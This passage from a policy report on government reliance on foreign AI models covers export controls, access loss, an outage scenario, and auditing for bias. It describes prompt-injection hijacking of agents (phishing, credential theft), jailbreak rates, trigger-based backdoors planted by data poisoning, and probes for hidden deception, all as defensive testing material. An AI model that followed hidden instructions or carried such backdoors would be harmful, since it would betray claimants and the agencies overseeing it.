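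Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In April 2025, one such letter stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence. The only public record of the letter was a notice Nvidia filed for its investors.

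The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order covered foreigners inside the United States because American law treats releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export".

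Mayer Brown's lawyers considered several parts of this unprecedented:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.
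- The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. It also offers a narrower reading, that BIS wanted to control dangerous cyber capabilities and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. That would only partly reassure a benefits agency, which has no use for those capabilities but may use the same model as customers who do.

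A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. A ruling might limit future letters, but the controls ended after 18 days, sooner than most lawsuits are decided. Until a court or Congress settles the matter, a foreign agency should assume that BIS can impose such controls again.

Hosting the model at home would not have preserved access, because the order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. Abdillahi notes that American jurisdiction generally follows the technology and the company, wherever the server is. Reddie points out that such restrictions have so far not covered open-weight models.

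### The AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule

The United States had tried to regulate exports of models before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse licences for countries outside a favoured list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained on certain American chips, but it exempted published weights.

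In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, although the text remained in force. A new rule removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The change did not make another shutdown harder, because neither legal ground in the June letter depended on the Diffusion Rule. A foreign agency might even have found the old rule easier to plan around, since it set out its threshold and favoured countries in advance.

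The November rule restricts remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent them in third countries. BIS now requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence covers the supply of chips, so BIS does not have to argue that renting out computing power is itself an export.

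The rule targets Chinese access and does not restrict other countries' access to American models, but it can affect where a government runs its own model. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An agency in one of these countries that wanted to run an open-weight model on new servers might have to wait for them. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. The rule could therefore push the agency towards an American cloud provider.

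An existing data centre can also come under the rule because of its other customers. If it already provides that much computing power to Chinese companies, it has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that licensing may delay access to computing capacity. The agency should ask its data-centre operator about large customers from the restricted countries and add the answer to its dependence map.

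### Other ways to lose access

Export controls are only one cause of lost access, and most of the others do not need a government order.

| Cause | Who decides | Likely warning | Effect on open weights already copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Supplier's government | None, if it comes by letter | They keep running |
| Sanctions | Any government whose rules the supplier follows | Little or none | They keep running, but support may end |
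| Regional ban | Supplier | Often weeks | They keep running, though the licence may forbid use |
| Retirement of a version | Supplier | Usually months | They keep running |
| Insolvency | Creditors and courts | Unpredictable | They keep running without updates |
| End of open releases | Developer or its government | Unpredictable | They keep running but become outdated |

A supplier may also cut off a customer because of sanctions imposed by a third jurisdiction. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had ordered the cut-off. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A government agency is a less likely target than an oil company, but a list of relevant jurisdictions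 should still include every large market in which the supplier does business.

Suppliers also choose to exclude some regions. OpenAI began blocking access from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are majority-owned from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. Open weights can carry similar limits. Meta's licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to companies based in the European Union, although people there may use products that others build with it. A European agency could copy the weights but would have no licence to run them.

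The retirement of an old version is much more ordinary, and any agency that uses a hosted model for several years should expect it. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. That is far too short for the invented agency, which needs 18 weeks to change suppliers. Moving to the same supplier's newer version would avoid the purchasing process and take about six weeks, which fits within the notice period. Customers therefore have a strong reason to stay with the same company.

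The risk of insolvency is harder to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most of the leading AI companies carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate, and warn that market forces, as well as governments, could interrupt supply. Still, investors value these companies very highly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at more than $900 billion around the time of the suspension. If a company of that size failed, its creditors would have good reason to keep a profitable service running while they looked for a buyer. For the benefits agency, the insolvency of its small local contractor is probably a more immediate risk.

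A government that uses Chinese open-weight models avoids the risk of an American shutdown, but it still needs future releases from Chinese developers. In 2020 China added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its list of export-controlled technologies, which complicated the sale of TikTok's American business. It could do the same with model weights, or a developer could decide to keep its best model closed.

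Losing access to a foreign model could affect governments that consider their own models national. National Law Review points out that Singapore's main public model, SEA-LION, moved to a base from Alibaba's Qwen family, and that the UAE's K2 Think also builds on Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, both countries would have to find another base for their next versions.

### Weaponised interdependence and the need for foreign revenue

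The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponised interdependence" in 2019. They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch other countries or cut them off. Their examples included SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

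Leading AI models fit the first part of this description well. According to National Law Review, the United States and China account for roughly 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI development. The June suspension showed that the United States can also exercise authority over a hub. But it is weak evidence of coercion, because Washington wanted changes from Anthropic and made no demand of any other country, and American customers lost the models too. The distinction may not matter much to a foreign agency, whose work on claims would stop whether it was the target or a bystander.

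Satellite navigation is a closer parallel. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, for Americans as well as foreigners, so that positions could be wrong by up to 100 metres. Its armed forces used an accurate signal. By the time President Clinton ended the practice, the military could deny the signal in a particular region, and businesses had found ways to correct the errors. The EU still approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, more than 16 years after the civilian GPS signal improved.

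American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s resemble the treatment of Mythos more closely. The government classified strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad or left foreign markets. Abdillahi argues that the policy ended because open-source alternatives made it hard to enforce, European countries acted together, and businesses wanted to sell. She warns that a similar two-tier arrangement for AI is a real possibility, with full capability in the United States and a weaker version elsewhere.

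Open-weight models could now make American export bans harder to justify, as open-source encryption did. In July 2026, US government testers judged a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If the gap is that small, a ban deprives foreign users of only months of progress and may be hard to justify for long. However, customers who lose access to a closed model have no copy to fall back on, unlike the people abroad who could keep and copy encryption software.

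The main reply is that American companies need foreign customers, so the United States would damage its own industry by cutting them off. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, its AI companies would suffer too. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that a trade association had objected to the Diffusion Rule on similar grounds, saying that it would "discourage the use of U.S. technology". That rule never took full effect, after protests from industry and allied governments. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, included a commitment to promote American technology around the world.

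A good deal of evidence supports this reply, but it mainly shows that commercial pressure helps to end restrictions. That pressure did not prevent the letter to Anthropic, because the company that stood to lose the revenue did not make the decision. The evidence also does not show that restrictions end quickly. Fable was unavailable for 19 days. Nvidia's H20 sales resumed after about three months, by which time the company had taken a charge of $5.5 billion. The encryption limits lasted for most of a decade. A benefits agency that can tolerate a queue for about a week would have been in difficulty in all three cases.

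The reply is also weaker for small countries, whose business matters less to the supplier. It is weaker for delays than for complete shutdowns, because keeping a new model from foreigners for a few months costs a company much less than withdrawing one they already pay for. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the American government's review of new models really is after what happened to Anthropic, so such delays may become common. They would be a serious problem for a national cyber-defence agency, which needs tools as good as its attackers', but a benefits agency could usually keep using the model it has.

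### A 19-day outage at the benefits agency

One case is not enough to estimate how likely another suspension is, but the agency can calculate how one would affect claimants. Suppose a letter like the one of 12 June covered every model from the agency's supplier, and the agency had no fallback model. With 20,000 claims in a 30-day month, about 12,670 would arrive in 19 days (20,000 × 19 ÷ 30). The 30 caseworkers can process 8,400 claims a month by hand, or 5,320 in 19 days. About 7,350 people would still be waiting when the model came back.

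| Length of outage | Claims received | Processed by hand | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 days | 5,000 | 2,100 | 2,900 |
| 19 days (Fable 5) | 12,670 | 5,320 | 7,350 |
| 90 days (roughly as long as the H20 restriction) | 60,000 | 25,200 | 34,800 |

The first row shows the longest queue the agency had decided it could tolerate. If the outage had started on the evening of 12 June, the queue would have passed that limit on 20 June, six days before the first exemptions.

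The queue would also outlast the outage. The agent could process the waiting claims quickly, but the permission plan also requires 3,300 caseworker hours for every 20,000 claims. The 7,350 waiting claims would take about 1,210 hours on top of the normal work. The only hours available for this are the 900 a month that caseworkers normally spend checking full grants. Even if they stopped all those checks, clearing the queue would take about 40 days, until around 10 August. During that time, nobody would check the grants that the agent makes alone, just after its supplier had changed the safety filter.

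The agency could repeat its trial on past claims before restarting the agent. That would take about three weeks and add roughly 8,120 claims to the queue, bringing the total to about 15,470. The queue would grow further because the trial would also take up caseworkers' time. It is easier to choose between a longer queue and an untested system before an outage than during one.

The agency should also decide in advance which claims its caseworkers would process first. People with no other income are an obvious priority. Staff would have to find them without the agent, so the claim form needs a question that identifies them.

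## Testing a foreign model for slanted or hidden behaviour

The agency may repeat its trial on past claims after an outage and still miss a fault that affects only a few kinds of claimant or appears only when someone deliberately triggers it. These faults are harder to rule out in a foreign model because its developer is subject to another government's authority and the agency usually knows little about how the model was trained.

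### What to look for

| Problem | How it might appear at the benefits agency | Basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Political slant or censorship | The agent stops work on a refugee's claim because her statement describes detention in Xinjiang | Compare sensitive subjects with neutral ones |
| Weak resistance to hostile instructions | An uploaded payslip contains hidden text telling the agent to change a bank account, and the agent obeys | Put harmless instructions in test documents |
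| Poorer output for some people or subjects | Decisions about people born in one region contain more mistakes | Run pairs of claims that differ in one detail |
| Backdoor | The agent approves any claim that contains a certain phrase | No reliable test |

Slant, weak resistance and uneven quality can arise by accident. A model learns from text in which some countries and languages appear far more often than others, and from people who rate its answers by their own standards. A backdoor is deliberate, but an outsider may have planted it without the developer's knowledge. Auditors can rarely establish motive, so they should record what the agent does and which claimants it harms.

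### The American government's tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published the best-known tests of this kind. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

One test measured how often agents were hijacked, meaning that they followed instructions a third party had hidden in material they read. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's older R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in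 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get past the model's rules. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The benefits agency should worry more about hijacking, because its caseworkers have no reason to jailbreak the agent, while every claimant can send it documents. Even the American models' hijacking rate of 4 per cent would be too high. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

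CAISI measured slant by counting how often answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. According to Ticong, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3 per cent.

Language made an even larger difference for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that CAISI tested in November 2025. It agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. An agency that tested such a model only in English would learn little about how it handles a claimant's letter in Chinese.

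Chinese models can improve at resisting hijacking. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on the model, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software that continually generates new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A supplier that quotes only a perfect score against known attacks has therefore left out the more important test, which uses new attacks tailored to the model.

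CAISI also tested the two groups under different conditions. It tested the American models as hosted services, with the suppliers' safety filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from its own copy of the weights. It warns that Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is useful to an agency choosing between a hosted American model and a Chinese one on its own servers, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from training.

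CAISI has an obvious national interest. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who later sent the letter to Anthropic, announced the DeepSeek results by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In its published findings, CAISI measured agreement with Chinese official claims but included no equivalent measure for American ones. Its instructions cover foreign influence through adversaries' systems, so an agency that uses an American model would need another source for a test of American influence.

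Some of CAISI's later findings go against that interest, which is a reason to take its measurements seriously. Besides the good result for GLM-5.2, it found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven sets of tasks. In 2025 it had reported the opposite for an earlier DeepSeek model. The measurements are more trustworthy than the Secretary's conclusion, which would apply equally to a foreign government buying from an American company.

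### Political answers from Chinese, American and European models

Academic studies confirm that Chinese models censor certain subjects. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the questions, while no American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

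DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent of the questions, and about 22 per cent of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. An invented answer is more dangerous in an office than a refusal, because a reader who does not know the facts has no reason to doubt it.

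Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese text in the training data could explain the difference. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models behaved much more like the American ones. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu think these rules may be an important cause, but caution that their comparison cannot prove it.

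Other studies test for a broader political outlook, with less consistent results. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its own description was. Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably, while American models working in English described Hong Kong's opposition and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, stood out as strongly progressive in French and Spanish. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

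Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, seem to contradict this. They gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and using Chinese prompts made only a slight difference.

Both findings could be right. Models from different countries probably learn their general values from largely the same text, a lot of it in English, and a developer can then use further training to restrict what they say on a few subjects. If so, an agency in a third country would get a model with foreign values from either supplier, though nobody intended it.

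*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) finds that a model's apparent politics depend on the questionnaire. It cites a study in which translating a German voting quiz into English moved models' positions by 3.5 points. The benefits agency can therefore infer very little from a label such as "left-leaning" about whether two claimants with the same income would get the same decision.

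Auditors can also mistake censorship for caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models agree to help with political influence campaigns, where a refusal normally counts as good behaviour. It also includes 50 factually grounded statements critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 18 per cent of those involving these statements. For ten of the 19 models tested, compliance fell by less than 10 points. An auditor who saw only DeepSeek's overall refusal rate could have taken these refusals as a sign of safety.

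The same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' answers, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by AWS did not. Most of the other models were Western, so the study measured difference from a Western norm. The result still shows that an agency cannot rely on someone else's test of a model with the same name, and has to test the service it will use.

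### Worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet

A political bias can also affect work unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1. It added phrases about the customer, such as their location, in 121 combinations. It ran each task five times with every combination, or 30,250 prompts in total. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should have made no difference.

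When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code without mentioning politically sensitive terms, 19 per cent of the code had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 per cent. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so an outside filter could not have caused the refusals.

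The evidence for the refusals is stronger than the evidence for the flaws. Each combination produced 250 responses. If they were independent, a gap as large as the one for Tibet would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and among 121 combinations a few such gaps are likely. The pattern across subjects is more persuasive than the Tibet gap alone, because the significant results included several subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive, among them Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. Another language model graded the code. It identified flawed code with 91 per cent accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also marked, but it might have graded code that mentioned Tibet more harshly. Removing the sensitive words before grading would have prevented this.

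In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the LessWrong user gersonkroiz reports trying to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and finding no noticeable difference. The test ran 20 tasks five times each with two of the trigger phrases and a control, giving 100 responses per phrase. A sample that small would miss a rise from 19 to 27 per cent about seven times in ten. The test also rated 85 per cent of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike had left out details of its method and that the people repeating it had no security background. The size of the effect, and perhaps its existence, therefore remains uncertain.

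CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for particular groups. It suggests that training on the Chinese Communist Party's values may have taught the model negative associations with certain names, which then affected other tasks. It also says that models from elsewhere may have similar biases with their own trigger words. To find such a bias, the benefits agency has to put the sensitive details into ordinary claims, because asking the model for its political opinions won't reveal it.

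### How few documents can plant a behaviour

A backdoor needs surprisingly little training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, report training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). They planted a simple behaviour by adding altered documents to the training data. The models wrote normally until a particular phrase appeared, then produced gibberish.

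The researchers found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were just as vulnerable. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage when the study poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

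Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where outsiders can publish or alter pages. An outsider could therefore plant a backdoor without the involvement of the supplier or its government, and a domestic model trained on the same web is exposed too. Some governments have banned particular Chinese models from official devices, but such bans do not address this risk.

The study assumed that the altered documents reached the training data, whereas a real developer might filter them out. The leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and an attacker might need more documents to plant something subtler than gibberish. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour, at a speed that varied between trials. The results show that poisoning could be practical, but they are not evidence that anyone has poisoned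 a model on sale.

### The chance of finding a rare behaviour

If a behaviour appears on a proportion p of ordinary prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random tests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the behaviour appears on 1 in 100,000 prompts. The benefits agent uses the model for nine of the ten steps in each claim (ordinary software calculates the amount), so a trial of 300 claims contains about 2,700 prompts.

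| Random tests | Chance of meeting the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 2,700 (the 300-claim trial) | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The agency could run 10,000 tests and still miss the behaviour. In live use, the agent sends about 180,000 prompts a month, so the behaviour would occur about 22 times a year. These figures also assume that the agency recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs. If it recognised only 80 per cent of cases, the chance of detection in 10,000 tests would fall from 9.5 to 7.7 per cent.

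Random testing with ordinary prompts will not find a well-chosen trigger, however many tests the agency runs, because an attacker can pick a phrase that nobody else would write. Guessing the phrase is also impractical. There are 10²⁰ ways to arrange five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 270 billion years. Souly and colleagues found that planted behaviour could be specific enough that similar-looking phrases did not set it off, so a near miss might give no warning.

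An attacker who knows the phrase could type it into a claim form. The agency's best protection is therefore to limit what the agent can do with one claim. Under the permission plan, a caseworker must approve a payment to a new account, and ordinary software sets the amount. The agent could still grant money to an ineligible person, but caseworkers redo a sample of 12 per cent of full grants from the original documents. If an attacker made ten such claims, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 72 per cent.

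### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send test claims through the same filters and settings as live ones | Cannot examine the model or prove which version answered, and the supplier may be able to read the tests |
| Weights | Test in private on a copy that does not change, and examine activity inside the model | Misses the supplier's filters and cannot show what the training data contained |
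| Training records | Trace where the data came from, and search for known suspicious documents | There is too much text to read, and testing behaviour still requires the model |

Hosted access is enough for most of the tests in this section, including those for hijacking and uneven quality. It is better than access to the weights for checking a hosted service, because it includes the service's filters. Its main weakness is that the supplier could learn the test questions, so the agency should keep some back for later rounds.

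Auditors who have a model's weights can look for differences they did not think to ask about. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes software that compares the internal activity of two models. The researchers used it to find a pattern associated with Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. To check what the pattern did, they strengthened or weakened it in small steps and had the models answer 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom.

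Training records help auditors find out who could have altered the data, but suppliers rarely provide them, even when they release a model's weights. Pythia, a family of research models, is an exception, with public code and copies of the models from many stages of training. Even with complete records, a backdoor would still be hard to find. In the data used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models, only about one word fragment in 620,000 came from an altered document, and an auditor would not know what to search for.

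Current methods can sometimes find a backdoor but cannot show that a model has none. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Anthropic's researchers found in 2024 that planted behaviours could survive it. Probes are a more promising method. A probe is a small program trained to recognise signs of a behaviour in a model's internal activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model does not put into words.

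A probe can detect such activity only while it is happening, so it may find nothing if the tests don't include the trigger. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a live agent than for approving one before purchase. An agency with only hosted access would need the supplier to run them, which is a problem if the agency distrusts the supplier.

### A test plan to repeat after each update

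The following plan uses the invented agency's numbers and works with hosted access.

1. **Record what is being tested.** Write down the model version, the filters, the instructions to the model and the version of the orchestration software. Send the tests by the same route as live claims, but with payments and letters switched off.

2. **Choose the subjects.** *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) offers a pattern to copy. It covers 12 subjects sensitive in China, with 80 questions on each, half of them broad and half specific. The agency's supplier is American, so its list should also include matters on which American policy is firm, such as work in Cuba or Iran. It should then add groups that might be treated badly at home. The researchers behind this question set used an American model to write it, and *Telling FIBS* used another to judge answers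 for censorship, so people who know the subjects should check both the questions and the marking.

3. **Run matched claims.** Take 300 past claims, disguise the claimants, and make a second version of each with one irrelevant detail changed, such as the place of birth. Run both versions five times, because the agent's answers vary anyway. Software can compare the decisions, so caseworkers need to read only the claims whose outcome changed, with the altered detail removed. If six claims get a worse decision after the change and none gets a better one, luck would explain a split that uneven only about 3 per cent of the time. With 20 subjects, one may still cross the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so repeat any suspicious result on new claims.

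4. **Try to hijack the agent.** Put harmless instructions in forms, payslips and emails, in every language that claimants use. Count what the agent does, since it may describe an instruction as suspicious and follow it anyway. Use known attacks as well as new ones, written by someone who has seen how the agent responded to earlier attempts.

5. **Include unclear claims.** Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot AI warns users of its Kimi K3 model that it may make unexpected decisions on their behalf when something is ambiguous. Other models may do the same. The agent should ask a caseworker when two documents disagree, and the test should count how often it guesses.

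6. **Set the pass marks in advance.** For example, the agency could reject any version that changes a bank account on a hidden instruction, even once. It should also keep the previous results, because a small decline from one version to the next is easier to see than a fault in a single score.

7. **Repeat the tests after every change** to the model, its filters, its instructions or the software around it. Until the new version passes, the agent should only draft decisions for caseworkers to make.

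To catch changes the supplier does not announce, the agency can also rerun 50 of the 300 unaltered claims each working day and compare the decisions with the stored ones. This would cover the whole set in six working days, so a broad rise in wrongful refusals should show up long before the first appeals arrive.

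## Choosing where the model runs and what replaces it

Daily reruns help the agency notice that its hosted model has changed, but the agency then needs another model to switch to. Where each model runs and who trained it determine how quickly the agency can switch and how much worse the replacement is.

### Four options for a government

The benefits agency now uses a foreign closed model through hosted access. It could instead run the same model in a data centre under local control, run a foreign open-weight model on the state's own computers, or use a model trained in its own country.

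Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, offer governments a framework for comparing ways to get a model on seven dimensions: sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available skills and energy, fit with national languages and laws, and how fast prices and capabilities are changing. They don't weight the dimensions, and they say no answer is right for every country. Some of them led the work on Singapore's and Switzerland's national models, so they know the costs first-hand but also have a reason to think building is worthwhile.

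The table applies the main practical questions to the four options.

| Option | Control | Capability | Cost | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed model, hosted access | Supplier can read claims, change the model and stop it | The best available | Rises with use, little to pay at the start | A few people to connect and test it |
| Same model in a local data centre | Version is more stable, but the supplier can end the licence or updates | The same, if the supplier offers its best model this way | Mostly fixed, so it suits heavy use | More people to configure it |
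| Foreign open-weight model run by the state | No outsider can read claims or stop the model | Some months behind, and further on small machines | Computers, electricity and upkeep | Engineers for servers, security and updates |
| Nationally trained model | The state or its partners also decide what goes into the training | Usually further behind, but can be better in local languages | All of the above, plus training | A research team as well as the engineers |

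The local closed model varies most from one contract to another. Lu and colleagues cite a dedicated copy on Amazon's Bedrock service and a private installation from the Canadian company Cohere. They say such arrangements keep sensitive data inside a controlled environment, but the protection depends on who controls that environment. The CLOUD Act still applies to a dedicated copy in an American company's cloud. A copy on the agency's own machines offers much better protection against disclosure, but the export order of June 2026 would still have covered it.

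A government can also combine a bought model with its own data. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way. Its software searches a private database for relevant records and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The technique protects the records only if the model also runs in a controlled environment.

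### Control over training and control over inference

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over training from control over inference. A state that controls training decides what text the model learns from and what values its developers reinforce, while one that controls inference decides who can read the prompts, which version runs and when it stops. A state can control inference without controlling training by running someone else's weights on its own computers.

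Training a leading model costs far more than running or adapting an existing one. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, the largest runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski give order-of-magnitude estimates for the other options. They estimate that domestic computers for running models on sensitive government work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than ten million.

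Most entries in the benefits agency's dependence map are powers the foreign developer has over inference. The developer would have none of those powers if the agency used an open-weight model on a public server. The agency would still inherit any slant or backdoor from the model's training, and it would have to provide its own safety filters.

Training a model that is a few years behind the leaders is much cheaper than keeping up with them. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $80 million in computing today would cost $10 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A model that far behind might be enough for a benefits agency, though probably not for national cyber defence.

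### How far open-weight models lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. On this index, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

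*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on a different general index. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, since the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that bars Chinese models therefore falls about three months further behind.

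A lag of this size may make little difference to a slow buyer. The benefits agency needs 18 weeks to buy, adapt and test a new model, so by the time today's best closed model went live there, an open-weight model would probably have matched it on general tests.

However, the best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. On a general index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed one, but the best that fits on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up has at least 64 AI chips. Mozilla's finding about hardware is more believable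 because it counts against the open models Mozilla campaigns for. An agency with one server can expect a lag well over the four months in the headline.

### The cyber tests and Kimi K3

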